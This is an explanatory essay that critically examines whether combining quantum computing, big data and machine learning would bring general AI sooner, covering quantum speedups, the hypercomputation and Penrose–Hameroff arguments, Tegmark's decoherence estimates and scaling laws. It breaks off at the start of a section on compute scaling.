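# Quantum computing, big data and machine learning: whether their combination brings general AI closer

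## The argument and the terms needed to judge it

Quantum computing stores information in quantum systems, such as single atoms or superconducting circuits, and calculates using the rules those systems obey. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program gets better at a task by adjusting itself to examples. The two fields developed largely separately. According to the convergence argument, which some researchers and companies accept, combining quantum computers with very large datasets and machine learning will bring general AI sooner than machine learning on ordinary computers alone.

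The argument is appealing because training AI systems takes enormous amounts of calculation and data, and quantum computers promise to make some calculations vastly faster. The particle physicist Maria Spiropulu and Hartmut Neven, who leads Google's quantum AI laboratory, give the standard example in *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI* (2026). They write that a quantum computer would need only hours to factor a 2,048-bit number, while an ordinary supercomputer would need trillions of years. Whether quantum computers would also speed up AI training depends on whether they are faster at the calculations that training requires.

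General AI is an AI system able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. Writers set different standards for it, so a forecast based on one standard does not apply to the others. *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence* (Grabowska and Gunia, 2024) treats "strong AI" as another name for general AI, but the philosopher John Searle's account of strong AI requires the machine to literally understand. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defines superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills.

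Big data are datasets too large to store or process on one ordinary machine. In this debate, they are mainly the text, images and measurements that developers use to train models. Popular versions of the argument often also mention cognitive computing, a label IBM promoted in the 2010s for systems, such as its Watson, that use large stores of data to answer questions and advise people. The term describes a kind of product more than a technique, and the argument doesn't need it.

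### Qubits, interference and measurement

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit, the unit of quantum information, has a state that is a weighted combination of the two, called a superposition and written α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. The weights α and β, called amplitudes, are complex numbers whose squared sizes add up to one. As Klusch, Lässig and colleagues (2024) explain in *Quantum Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the field, measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|², and leaves the qubit in the state that matches the result. If α is 0.6 and β is 0.8, a measurement gives 0 in 36% of cases and 1 in 64%. The measurement destroys the amplitudes, so measuring the qubit again reveals nothing more about them, and a theorem of quantum mechanics rules out copying an unknown state beforehand.

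Each added qubit doubles the number of amplitudes. Two qubits have four possible readings (00, 01, 10 and 11), each with its own amplitude. Three qubits have eight amplitudes, and *n* qubits have 2ⁿ, which is about a million billion for 50 qubits. Most states of multiple qubits are entangled, meaning that describing each qubit separately does not fully describe the whole.

Adding qubits makes the number of amplitudes grow exponentially, but nobody can read the amplitudes. Measuring 50 qubits returns 50 bits, the same number as reading 50 ordinary bits. Even Grabowska and Gunia, who are sceptics, write that computing power grows exponentially with the number of qubits, and much of the confusion starts with that claim.

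Amplitudes are useful because, unlike probabilities, they can be negative and so can cancel. The smallest example uses a single qubit and an operation called the Hadamard gate. The gate turns |0⟩ into an equal combination of |0⟩ and |1⟩, each with amplitude 1/√2. It turns |1⟩ into the same combination, except that the amplitude of |1⟩ is −1/√2. Applying the gate once to |0⟩ and then measuring gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, like a fair coin toss. Applying it twice before measuring gives 0 every time, whereas a second coin toss is as random as the first. This is because two routes lead to the reading 1, one through |0⟩ and one through |1⟩, and their amplitudes are +½ and −½, which sum to zero. The two routes to the reading 0 have amplitudes of +½ each, which sum to one. This cancelling and reinforcing is called interference, and quantum algorithms depend on it. Their designers have to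 make the routes to wrong answers cancel and the routes to right ones reinforce each other, without knowing in advance which answers are right.

That is also why the popular picture of a quantum computer "trying all answers at once" is wrong. Suppose 20 qubits are in an equal superposition of all 1,048,576 possible readings, each standing for one candidate solution. A quantum circuit can check every candidate in a single pass, but measuring the qubits at that point returns one candidate at random. The chance that it is the right one is less than one in a million, no better than guessing. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, has spent years correcting this misconception. In his letter *Speaking truth to parallelism*, he pointed out that measurement outcomes are random and that the try-everything view is therefore mistaken. He was responding to a report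 in The Economist that a machine from the company D-Wave could in principle find the best solution to a hard problem in one shot. Aaronson (2022) observed that many of the companies, investors and government agencies now paying for the technology still see quantum computing as "pixie dust" that tries every solution in parallel and picks the best.

### Quadratic and exponential speedups

Interference speeds up the 20-qubit search, but by less than the popular picture suggests. Grover's algorithm, the standard quantum method for searching without clues, repeatedly checks the candidates in superposition and then shifts a little amplitude towards the one that passes the check. After about 800 rounds, nearly all the amplitude is on the right candidate and a measurement finds it. An ordinary computer would need around half a million guesses on average. This is called a quadratic speedup because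 it reduces a task of N steps to about the square root of N.

Each round uses a subroutine that gives the algorithm access to the data or the test in superposition. Computer scientists call each use an oracle query, and they often count only queries when they state a speedup, although the subroutine also needs hardware to run on. In their table of quantum methods for machine learning, Spiropulu and Neven warn that Grover's algorithm needs an efficient oracle and that its speedup appears only at long running times.

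With an exponential speedup, the number of quantum steps grows with the logarithm of the problem size, or a power of the logarithm, while the number of ordinary steps grows with the size itself or faster. Suppose a problem has about a billion entries (2³⁰) and a quantum algorithm needs the cube of the logarithm, 30³ or 27,000 steps. An algorithm with a quadratic speedup would need about 33,000, so the difference at this size is small. If the problem size is squared, to 2⁶⁰, the quadratic speedup still requires over a billion steps, while the exponential one requires 216,000.

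Quantum computers would be exceptionally fast at a few specific tasks, including factoring, but only modestly better at most others, as Aaronson wrote in *The Limits of Quantum Computers* (2008). According to the record on openparliament.ca, the computer scientist Gilles Brassard told a Canadian parliamentary committee that there is strong evidence against anything beyond a quadratic improvement for NP-hard problems, a large family that includes many routing, scheduling and packing tasks. Spiropulu and Neven are more hopeful about optimization and mention recent algorithms that sometimes need exponentially fewer steps, but they note in a table that speedups beyond the quadratic exist only for very specific optimization problems. The two positions are compatible because a problem with special structure can allow far more interference than the general case does. The practical question is whether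 the computations inside machine learning have that structure.

An algorithm that takes fewer steps can still take more time. If each quantum step takes far longer than an ordinary one, a quadratic speedup saves time only on very large problems. The break-even point is the problem size or running time beyond which the quantum computer finishes first.

Errors are the main reason that quantum steps are slow and require so much hardware. Qubits lose their state through contact with their surroundings, and every operation on them is slightly imprecise. If one operation in a thousand fails, a calculation of a million operations will have about a thousand failures, and its result will be noise. Ordinary memory can be protected by keeping three copies and taking a majority vote, which reduces a failure rate of one in a thousand to about three in a million. Quantum engineers cannot copy an unknown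 state, so they spread it over many entangled qubits and measure only whether neighbouring qubits agree. This exposes errors without revealing the information, which would destroy it. The individual, error-prone qubits in the hardware are called physical qubits, and a group of them that works as one reliable qubit is called a logical qubit. Grabowska and Gunia cite forecasts of at least 1,000 physical qubits for each logical one, though the ratio depends on the quality of the hardware and on the error-correcting code. A fault-tolerant quantum computer is one whose error correction allows long calculations on logical qubits. Klusch and colleagues stress that the proofs of large speedups assume such a machine.

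### How a neural network learns

An artificial neuron takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and gives an output that depends on the sum. In the original design, it fired only if the sum passed a threshold, but modern networks mostly use smoother rules. A neural network consists of layers of these neurons, each layer feeding the next. Its weights store what it has learned.

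Training means finding good weights, and a network with a single weight can show how it works. Let the weight be 0.5 and the input 2, so that the output is 1, while the right answer in the training data is 3. The squared error is 4. Calculus gives the slope of this error as −8, so raising the weight lowers the error. The training program therefore raises the weight slightly, say by 0.05 times the slope's size, to 0.9. Now the output is 1.8 and the squared error 1.44. One more step brings the error to about 0.52. This procedure is called gradient descent. A large model has billions of weights or more, and an algorithm called backpropagation computes the slopes for all of them in one pass backwards through the layers. For a language model, the right answer is mostly the next fragment of a text that somebody has already written, which is why such models can train on so much data.

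Nearly all the work consists of multiplying and adding large arrays of numbers. Developers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP) and call the total "compute". Researchers have fitted formulas, known as scaling laws, that predict a model's error from its size and the amount of training data. Error falls fairly steadily as compute and data increase, at least within the range measured so far.

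Two features of this training loop matter for a quantum computer. Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, and each uses different data. In *The Holy Grail of Quantum Artificial Intelligence*, Gabor, Sünkel and colleagues (2020) imagined a quantum algorithm that performs all the steps in superposition instead of in sequence. They judged that removing the loop might be the biggest gain quantum computing could offer AI, but none of the approaches they surveyed had managed it. They also saw a reason why it might never work. Modern methods work especially well only with very large amounts of data, and quantum computers have very little memory, so the need to feed in the data in small portions may keep the loop in place.

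A more modest line of research keeps the training loop but replaces the neural network with a trainable quantum circuit, which is a quantum program with adjustable settings. The quantum computer runs the circuit and measures the result, an ordinary computer adjusts the settings, and the cycle repeats.

### Where the argument comes from

The idea that faster hardware will bring general AI is decades old, and for most of that time quantum computing had almost no part in it. Later writers have treated Bostrom's 1998 paper as a source of the quantum version. In it, he multiplied the brain's 10¹¹ neurons by about 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal to get roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. A rival estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec, scaled up from the retina, was 10¹⁴. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10¹². Bostrom calculated that if speeds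 kept doubling every 12 to 18 months, machines would reach 10¹⁴ between 2004 and 2008 and 10¹⁷ between 2015 and 2024. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reasoned the same way and expected cheap machines to have the required hardware in the 2020s.

Grabowska and Gunia overstate Bostrom's position when they write that he tied superintelligence to a growth in computing power that quantum technology would drive. He mentions "maybe quantum computing" in a note on the longer term, alongside molecular nanotechnology. The main text does mention quantum transistors, but those are components for ordinary computers. He also assumed throughout that a model of the brain would not have to copy any quantum effects involved in human thinking. His forecast rested on ordinary chips and was still tentative. In a 2008 postscript, he put the chance of superintelligence by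 2033 at under 50%.

Fifteen years later, quantum computing still had only a small part in the argument. Grabowska and Gunia also cite the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, whose essay *Artificial General Intelligence and the Future of Humanity* (2013) lists technologies that will contribute to the singularity, a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence transforms human life beyond prediction. The list includes genetic engineering, nanotechnology, robotics, links between brains and computers, and quantum computing, which again comes with a "maybe". Goertzel doesn't mention quantum computing among his reasons for thinking that general AI may be close, which are faster computers and networks, better algorithms, robots and virtual worlds, cognitive science and the internet.

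According to Grabowska and Gunia, the outlook for ordinary chips changed in between. Ray Kurzweil, the best-known forecaster of the singularity, had tied it to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. As that growth slowed, quantum computers began to look like a way to continue it, and since 2017 several authors have written that quantum computers would bring the singularity sooner. Some of these claims rest on the belief that quantum computers can solve problems no ordinary computer could solve even with unlimited time (hypercomputation), which Grabowska and Gunia reject.

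Gabor and colleagues gave a more sober version of the argument in 2020. They started from a calculation by OpenAI researchers that the compute used for AI breakthroughs had been doubling every 3.5 months, compared with 18 months for Moore's law. They reasoned that progress would slow, research would become exponentially more expensive, or somebody would find more efficient algorithms or new sources of computing power. They wrote that graphics chips and other special hardware could not provide an exponential speedup to match the demand, "but quantum computing might". That depends largely on whether quantum computers can provide exponential speedups for problems that AI needs solved.

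The fullest recent statement of the argument is an essay by Spiropulu and Neven in *Dædalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Both have a professional stake in the matter, since Neven works at Google and Spiropulu cofounded a quantum networking company. They argue that quantum computing and AI will merge into "Quantum AI", meaning AI with access to quantum computational resources. They count AI as about 75 years old and predict that the merger will happen well before it turns one hundred, in roughly 2050. Neither the thesis nor the prediction mentions general AI.

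Their definition of Quantum AI requires only access to quantum resources. An ordinary language model that sends a chemistry problem to a quantum computer over the internet would therefore qualify, even if it was trained entirely in an ordinary data centre. The prediction could come true without bringing general AI any closer.

Spiropulu and Neven also argue from physics. They reason that information must take the form of a configuration of matter, so the laws of physics decide which operations are possible, and the most advanced AI will therefore end up using the richest set of operations that physics allows. This is plausible as a claim about the very long run, but it doesn't tell us when this will happen, because an operation can be possible for decades before it is worth paying for. It also doesn't show that intelligence needs the extra operations.

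### The premises

Nobody seems to have set out the convergence argument step by step, but the pieces are all in the *Dædalus* essay or close to it. To get from quantum computers to an earlier general AI, an advocate needs something like this:

1. A shortage of compute and data is what holds general AI back.
2. Quantum computers speed up the computations that training and running AI models consist of.
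3. Quantum computers can take in large datasets without losing the speedup in the process.
4. The technologies strengthen one another, as AI helps to build better quantum computers and those in turn improve AI.
5. Useful quantum computers arrive early enough to matter.

Spiropulu and Neven use history to support the claim about compute and data. They argue that the neural networks of the 1950s and those behind today's language models are not fundamentally different, that the learning algorithms have hardly changed, and that hardware and large datasets made the difference. The record of backpropagation gives this some support. In 1998 Bostrom thought that the method worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons and scaled badly beyond that, but it now trains vastly larger models. Spiropulu and Neven add that hardware is hitting limits again. They put the energy for training one large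 language model at about 10 gigawatt-hours, which a nuclear power plant delivers in ten hours. That is a heavy demand, but it does not yet block progress, and general AI may still require something other than the hardware and data that have driven AI progress so far.

Spiropulu and Neven count at least seventy known algorithms with a quantum advantage in scaling, and say many of them are useful for AI. Researchers have proposed quantum versions of most machine-learning methods. But Spiropulu and Neven acknowledge that nobody knows yet whether these theoretical advantages matter in practice, because machine learning advances mostly by trial and error and today's quantum computers are too small for the trials. The central premise of the convergence argument therefore has some mathematical support but has not been shown to hold in practice.

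Quantum computers look least suited to handling large datasets. A quantum computer has exponentially many amplitudes, but only a comparatively small number of bits can go in or come out. Spiropulu and Neven acknowledge that this has given quantum computers a reputation for suiting small data and big compute, whereas machine learning today needs both to be big. One proposed remedy is quantum random access memory (QRAM), a device that would return many stored data items in superposition. The essay's most striking estimate of savings in training depends on QRAM, which they call "still aspirational" at large scale. They also point to methods that don't need it, such as quantum oracle sketching, which builds oracle queries from a stream of ordinary data samples without storing them. Aaronson had raised similar doubts a decade earlier. Responding in *Read the fine print* (2015) to algorithms that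 promised exponential speedups for machine learning and for finding patterns in big data, he argued that a real speedup depends on the details.

The virtuous cycle that Spiropulu and Neven describe, in which quantum computing and AI improve each other, so far runs mostly one way. AI already helps engineers decode errors, tune quantum processors and inspect chips. The improvements that quantum computers could bring to AI are largely still to come, and until they arrive the cycle won't speed up progress much.

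The essay gives a rough date for Quantum AI but none for general AI, so an advocate needs another source to show that the quantum computers come first.

Quantum computers could bring general AI sooner by making training cheaper only if the claims about the bottleneck, the speedup, the data and the timing are all true. The virtuous cycle isn't required, and only affects the speed of progress once those claims hold. Spiropulu and Neven spend much of their essay on another route that avoids some of these requirements, in which a quantum computer simulates molecules or materials to produce training data for an ordinary model. No large dataset would have to enter the quantum computer, and no quantum algorithm would have to train anything. The benefit would be narrower, however, since data about molecules improve models of molecules.

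### Three different conclusions

People discussing quantum computing and AI tend to mix up three claims: that general AI needs quantum computing, that quantum computing would bring general AI sooner, and that it would make AI systems more useful in some fields. These claims differ greatly in strength, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

To show that general AI needs quantum computing, someone would have to find intellectual work that people can do but no ordinary computer can do in a reasonable time, or show that human reasoning depends on quantum computation in the brain. Factoring huge numbers doesn't qualify, because people can't do it either. Spiropulu and Neven come closest to claiming that quantum computing is necessary when they discuss consciousness and free will, but those are separate from the ability to do intellectual work. Grabowska and Gunia find nothing to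 suggest that general intelligence depends on quantum effects. A general AI running on ordinary chips would refute the claim that quantum computing is necessary, and each further human task that ordinary systems master makes that claim less likely. Slow progress in quantum hardware weakens every other version of the argument but not this one, because if general AI needed quantum computers, it would have to wait for them.

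The convergence argument itself is the claim that quantum computing would speed up the arrival of general AI, so it fails if quantum computers arrive after general AI. Testing the claim directly would mean comparing a future with quantum computers to one without, and nobody can observe both. Researchers can instead compare the money and time that quantum and ordinary computers need for the same task. Strong evidence would be a quantum computer that trains or runs a model to the same error as the best ordinary hardware of its day, for less money or in less time, with data loading and error correction included. A proof that counts only oracle queries is much weaker evidence, as is a win over a weak ordinary algorithm. Even a real saving would matter only if it eased something that was holding general AI back. Advocates should also say how much sooner they expect general AI to arrive, since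 a speedup could mean a month or twenty years.

The claim that quantum computing would make AI more useful in some fields is much easier to support, and most of the concrete examples in the *Dædalus* essay support only this claim. They concern better training data for chemistry, the structure of proteins, and matter under the extreme conditions inside a fusion fuel target. Spiropulu and Neven compare two AI systems, one of which can get optimization results from a quantum machine that no ordinary computer could supply, and conclude that it would be the more valuable. They are right, but this access would not make the system more intelligent, just as a good laboratory makes a chemist more valuable but not more intelligent. Evidence from a single field would be enough to establish the claim, for example if a model trained on quantum-generated data predicted laboratory measurements better than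 a model trained on the best data that ordinary computers could produce for the same money. Such a result would bear on the date of general AI only if the field fed back into AI, such as materials for better chips, and that link would need its own evidence.

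## Whether general intelligence needs quantum physics

If general AI needs quantum computing, no ordinary computer will ever do nearly all the intellectual work that people do, however large or fast it becomes. There are two main arguments for this conclusion. One relies on hypercomputation, the supposed ability of quantum computers to solve problems that ordinary ones never could:

1. General intelligence involves solving some problems that no ordinary computer can ever solve.
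2. Quantum computers can solve those problems.
3. So general AI needs a quantum computer.

The other relies on the brain:

1. People think by means of quantum effects in the brain.
2. Ordinary computers cannot reproduce what those effects contribute to thinking.
3. Quantum computers can.
4. So general AI needs a quantum computer.

The hypercomputation argument fails because quantum computers cannot compute anything that ordinary computers couldn't, given enough time and memory. The argument from the brain has very little evidence, and its best-known version would rule out general intelligence on quantum computers as well as ordinary ones.

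### Quantum computers solve no problem that ordinary ones cannot

There are problems that no ordinary computer can solve. In the 1930s Alan Turing described a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a finite table of rules. Such a machine can do any calculation that an ordinary computer can. Turing proved that no such machine can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

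Suppose a program H could always correctly predict whether a given program will stop on a given input. One could then write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to predict whether that program will stop when given its own text, and then does the opposite. When D is given its own text, it runs forever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will run forever. H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

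A quantum computer cannot solve the halting problem either, because an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one. The state of *n* qubits is a list of 2ⁿ amplitudes, which an ordinary program can store and update with simple arithmetic. For example, to apply a Hadamard gate to one qubit, the program takes each pair of amplitudes *a* and *b* whose readings differ only in that qubit, and replaces them with (*a* + *b*)/√2 and (*a* − *b*)/√2. At the end it squares the size of each amplitude to get the probability of that reading. The amplitudes may have endless decimals, but the program can keep as many digits as it needs. If a quantum computer could solve the halting problem, the ordinary program simulating it could too, and Turing proved that no ordinary program can.

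Grabowska and Gunia mention simulation in a single sentence and spend much longer on an argument from physics. A qubit's amplitudes can take infinitely many values, so a single qubit seems to hold infinite information, and several proposals for quantum hypercomputation build on this. Grabowska and Gunia answer that a finite region of space can hold only finite information, a limit called the Bekenstein bound. They add Alexander Holevo's 1973 theorem that nobody can extract more than one bit from one qubit. They also cite the mathematician Martin Davis, who observed that schemes for hypercomputation usually assume something infinite from the start, such as infinite memory or infinitely precise measurement.

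Their conclusion is right, but the simulation argument reaches it more directly and without limiting the size of the machine. That argument assumes that the machine obeys quantum mechanics as physicists now know it. Some other proposals drop that assumption, or depend on loops in time that nobody has observed.

### The simulation can take far too long

An ordinary computer can simulate any quantum computation given enough time, but the time needed may be impractically long. Storing the amplitudes of 50 qubits at 16 bytes each takes about 18 petabytes. For 300 qubits, there are more amplitudes than atoms in the visible universe. A program can save memory by adding up the paths to each measurement result one at a time, but the number of paths also grows exponentially.

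This leaves a weaker version of the hypercomputation argument, in which ordinary computers could do everything that general intelligence requires, but not in a reasonable time. Computer scientists treat a problem as efficiently solvable if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. They call this polynomial time. Four classes of problem matter here:

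- P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.
- BPP contains those it can solve in polynomial time if it may make random choices and give a wrong answer in up to a third of runs. Repeating the run and taking a majority vote makes errors as rare as anyone likes.
- BQP is the same as BPP, but for quantum computers.
- NP contains the problems whose solutions an ordinary computer can check in polynomial time, however hard they are to find. A completed sudoku is easy to check, and so are the factors of a large number.

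Quantum computers can efficiently solve everything in BPP. The class of problems they can solve efficiently is called BQP, and most experts believe it is larger than BPP, with factoring as the standard example of a problem outside BPP. But as Spiropulu and Neven acknowledge, nobody has fully proved how these classes relate. Most experts also believe that the hardest problems in NP lie outside BQP.

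The weaker argument requires evidence that people solve problems that quantum computers can solve efficiently but ordinary computers can't. Factoring is not an example, since people are bad at it too. Grabowska and Gunia add that such tasks don't seem to have mattered much for human survival.

Even if part of human reasoning is a hard problem in the mathematical sense, it doesn't follow that general intelligence needs quantum physics. Working out exact probabilities in a large network of connected beliefs, for example, is at least as hard as any problem in NP. But Grabowska and Gunia, discussing such networks, note that the evidence suggests people look for satisfactory solutions rather than the best possible ones. An ordinary computer can do that too. Access to data also makes ordinary algorithms more powerful, as Spiropulu and Neven note, so a machine may learn from examples what it could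 not efficiently calculate from scratch.

### Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose gave the best-known argument that human thought is beyond any computer, developing an idea that the philosopher John Lucas had published in 1961. The argument starts from a theorem of Kurt Gödel's. For any set F of axioms and rules for arithmetic that a computer could apply, Gödel showed how to construct a statement G about whole numbers that is true exactly when F cannot prove it. If F is consistent, meaning that it never leads to a contradiction, then F cannot prove G, so G is true.

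In outline, Penrose's argument is this:

1. Suppose that everything mathematicians can see to be true follows from some set of mechanical rules F.
2. If F is consistent, it cannot prove its own Gödel statement G.
3. Mathematicians can see that G is true.
4. So mathematicians can see something that does not follow from F, which contradicts the supposition.

The weak step is the claim that mathematicians can see that G is true. Gödel's theorem shows only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F itself can prove that conditional statement. To conclude that G is true, mathematicians would have to know that the rules behind their own thinking are consistent. In 1960, the philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this objection to an earlier version of the argument. If such rules exist, they are presumably very complicated, and nobody could write them down at present, let alone verify that they never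 lead to a contradiction.

Mathematicians also make mistakes. They publish false proofs, and Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the axioms that Gottlob Frege had proposed as a foundation for arithmetic. Gödel's theorem limits what a consistent set of rules can prove, but it doesn't stop a fallible program from accepting G on the same grounds as a fallible person. Penrose has answered his critics at length but has persuaded few logicians.

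Even if Penrose is right, his argument doesn't support the claim that general AI needs a quantum computer. It applies to everything a Turing machine can do, and that includes everything a quantum computer can do, because an ordinary computer can simulate any quantum computer. Penrose therefore looked for physics that no computer can simulate. He proposed that gravity makes superpositions collapse, and that the collapse is not computable under a theory of quantum gravity that physicists have yet to discover. A machine that used such a process would be quite different from the quantum computers that companies are now building.

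### How long superpositions could last in the brain

Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff proposed that these collapses take place in microtubules, hollow protein cylinders that help cells keep their shape. Their proposal is the most developed version of the claim that people think by means of quantum effects. All atoms obey quantum mechanics, including those in the brain, so the claim depends on whether superpositions there last long enough to affect thinking.

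The main obstacle is decoherence. When a superposition interacts with its surroundings, information about which state it is in leaks into them, and interference becomes impossible to observe. What remains behaves like an ordinary random choice. Engineers carefully isolate qubits from such contact, but this isolation would be difficult in the brain because it is warm and wet.

The physicist Max Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how quickly decoherence would destroy a neuron's superposition of firing and resting. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane, which is roughly 10 nanometres thick. In the superposition, each of these ions would be on both sides of the membrane at once. A single collision with a water molecule or another ion is enough to reveal where an ion is. With a million ions exposed to such collisions,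 the superposition would last about 10⁻²⁰ seconds.

For microtubules, Tegmark considered an electrical pulse, carrying about a thousand units of charge, in a superposition of two places along the tube. The nearest ion alone would destroy the superposition in about 10⁻¹³ seconds. A neuron takes a ten-thousandth to a thousandth of a second to fire, and he put the timescale of speech, thought and movement at a hundredth of a second to one second, so the superposition would disappear at least a hundred billion times too soon to affect them. His estimates are rough, but no plausible correction to the neuron figure would make a superposition there last long enough. Even if only one ion crossed the membrane, it would last about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds.

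Tegmark also argued that a better-shielded quantum process elsewhere in the brain would make no difference, because it would decohere as soon as it communicated with the neurons. His argument is less convincing for intellectual work than for consciousness, which was his subject. A quantum computer also loses its superposition when somebody reads the result, but only after finishing the calculation. A shielded process in the brain could in principle work the same way, though nobody has found one.

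In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński defended the microtubule theory against Tegmark. They agreed that superpositions of firing and resting neurons are unlikely, but said the theory doesn't need them. Their main objection was that Tegmark had not analysed what the Penrose–Hameroff theory proposes, which is that the proteins in the microtubule wall are in a superposition of two shapes. The two versions of each atomic nucleus would then be only about the width of a nucleus apart, roughly a ten-millionth of the distance Tegmark assumed. They also objected that his formula makes superpositions last longer at higher temperatures, when heat should shorten them. *Quantum Models of Mind*, a 2004 paper on the dispute, reports a mistake in their own treatment of temperature.

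With their corrections, Hagan and colleagues got a time of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. That is still too short for their own theory, in which a superposition of a billion proteins takes about half a second to collapse, though a larger one would collapse sooner. They reached 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds only by supposing that energy from the cell's metabolism keeps the water around the microtubules in order, and that a gel of another protein, actin, extends this protection. These suggestions about what might happen in a cell make the theory harder to rule out, but they aren't evidence that the brain holds such superpositions, let alone calculates with them.

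Other evidence has the same limitation. *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* reports that a microtubule-stabilizing drug delayed loss of consciousness under anaesthesia. This suggests that microtubules play some part in anaesthesia, but the drug could also affect their many ordinary functions in a cell. The paper also discusses brain scans that some researchers interpret as signs of entanglement. That interpretation assumes that no ordinary process could produce the signals.

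Some quantum theories of mind do not involve quantum computing. *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), a reply that reused Tegmark's title, presents a theory in which decoherence plays a constructive role. It states that the quantum effects involved are not the ones quantum computers use. If that theory were true, it would give no reason to build general AI on a quantum computer.

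### Testing consciousness with xenon

The latest attempt to connect the mind with quantum physics comes partly from researchers at Google. In *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience*, Neven, Zalcman and colleagues (2024) propose that a moment of consciousness occurs whenever a superposition forms, rather than when it collapses, as Penrose had proposed. They argue against his version that if measuring one of several entangled particles gave them all an experience, people could use this to send messages faster than light. They also reject his idea that gravity causes collapse, since experiments have found no sign of this.

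They want to test the idea with xenon, a gas that works as an anaesthetic. Xenon comes in several isotopes, which have the same chemistry but different numbers of neutrons. Some have a nuclear spin, a quantum property that can be in superposition, and others have none. In 2018 a Chinese group anaesthetized 80 mice with four isotopes, 20 per isotope. The two isotopes with spin were about 30% less potent than the two without. Neven and colleagues suggest that the spins may have counteracted the anaesthetic by contributing to larger superpositions and so to richer experience.

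They are cautious about this result, noting that two out of three biomedical experiments cannot be reproduced. They plan to repeat it with fruit flies and brain organoids, small clusters of brain tissue grown in a laboratory, using enough of each to get reliable statistics. A further step would be to test whether nerve tissue can pass entanglement from one qubit to another. In the final experiment, researchers would link a person's brain to a quantum computer and ask whether the person's experience became richer. Scientific American's *Experiments Prepare to Test Whether Consciousness Arises from Quantum Weirdness* describes this experiment as purely conceptual for now.

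The xenon results were still unpublished in early 2026. *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness*, a review from March 2026, describes them as forthcoming. Spiropulu and Neven write that early data show that the isotopes differ in potency, but they give no figures. According to Phoenix Bioscience Core's *Google selects U of A for quantum research group focused on life sciences* (2026), a University of Arizona team will also study how xenon isotopes affect anaesthesia.

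If the isotope effect is real, it will be an important finding about anaesthetics, but it will not establish the theory of consciousness. Nuclear spin might simply change how strongly xenon acts on a protein, without any large or lasting superposition in the brain. The effect would also provide almost no evidence about whether ordinary computers can do intellectual work. Neven and colleagues themselves distinguish consciousness from intelligence, observing that a bad toothache fills a person's consciousness without involving any particular intelligence, and that large language models, which run on ordinary hardware, now arguably pass the Turing test.

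An AI system that did nearly all human intellectual work without feeling anything would still be a general AI. Consciousness would matter here only if some of that work required it. Penrose believes that mathematical understanding does, so the case that general AI needs quantum physics depends heavily on whether his argument from Gödel's theorem works. The xenon experiments don't test whether mathematical understanding requires consciousness.

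### Speed still matters

Grabowska and Gunia conclude from the failure of hypercomputation that quantum computers cannot contribute to superintelligence. They reason that superintelligence depends on growing computing power, and that mathematics and physics limit what any machine can compute. This doesn't follow. The fastest supercomputer of 1997 could solve the same problems as today's machines, given enough time and memory. Hardware has since improved only in speed, memory and cost, yet this has made an enormous difference to AI. Quantum computers could matter in the same way, even though they can't solve any problem that is impossible for classical computers.

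They seem to reach this conclusion because they repeatedly treat problems that are slow to solve as impossible. They write that, before Peter Shor found his quantum algorithm in 1994, no machine could factor integers in finite time. But a computer that tries every possible divisor will always finish. They also use "quantum supremacy" to mean solving problems previously thought unsolvable, and conclude that it looks infeasible. The term normally means doing something that no ordinary computer can do in a practical amount of time, which Google says its machines have already done. And they say that exponential speedups arise only in "special quantum cases", although factoring a whole number is not a quantum problem.

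The paper's hardware figures were also old. It appeared in 2024 but names a 72-qubit Google chip and a 65-qubit IBM chip as the largest quantum computers. IBM had announced a 433-qubit chip in 2022 and a 1,121-qubit chip in December 2023. This doesn't affect the paper's case against hypercomputation, which holds for any number of qubits. But it weakens the claim that nobody had a promising design for large-scale quantum computing, because a reader can't tell from these figures how far the field had got.

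Grabowska and Gunia have a better argument about speed. They report that quantum methods can give a quadratic speedup in choosing actions in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error. But the system also has to try those actions and see what happens. Faster calculation doesn't reduce the number of trials it needs, which is a serious limit when the trials take place in the physical world.

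They argue less convincingly that faster versions of existing AI would bring only limited progress because those systems are specialized and lack general reasoning. This claim was already debatable when they made it. Whether such systems become more general with more computation is a question about machine learning, and theorems about what computers can compute don't settle it.

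## Whether more computation brings general AI sooner

The first premise of the convergence argument is that a shortage of compute and data holds general AI back. For compute, this is true only if models keep improving as developers use more compute to train them, and if that improvement eventually leads to general AI. Researchers have measured the first in detail, but the second is still in dispute.

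### What ten times more compute buys

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its error, or loss, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 14% would have a loss of about 2, and one that always gave it 100% would have a loss of 0.

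Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted the results with this formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

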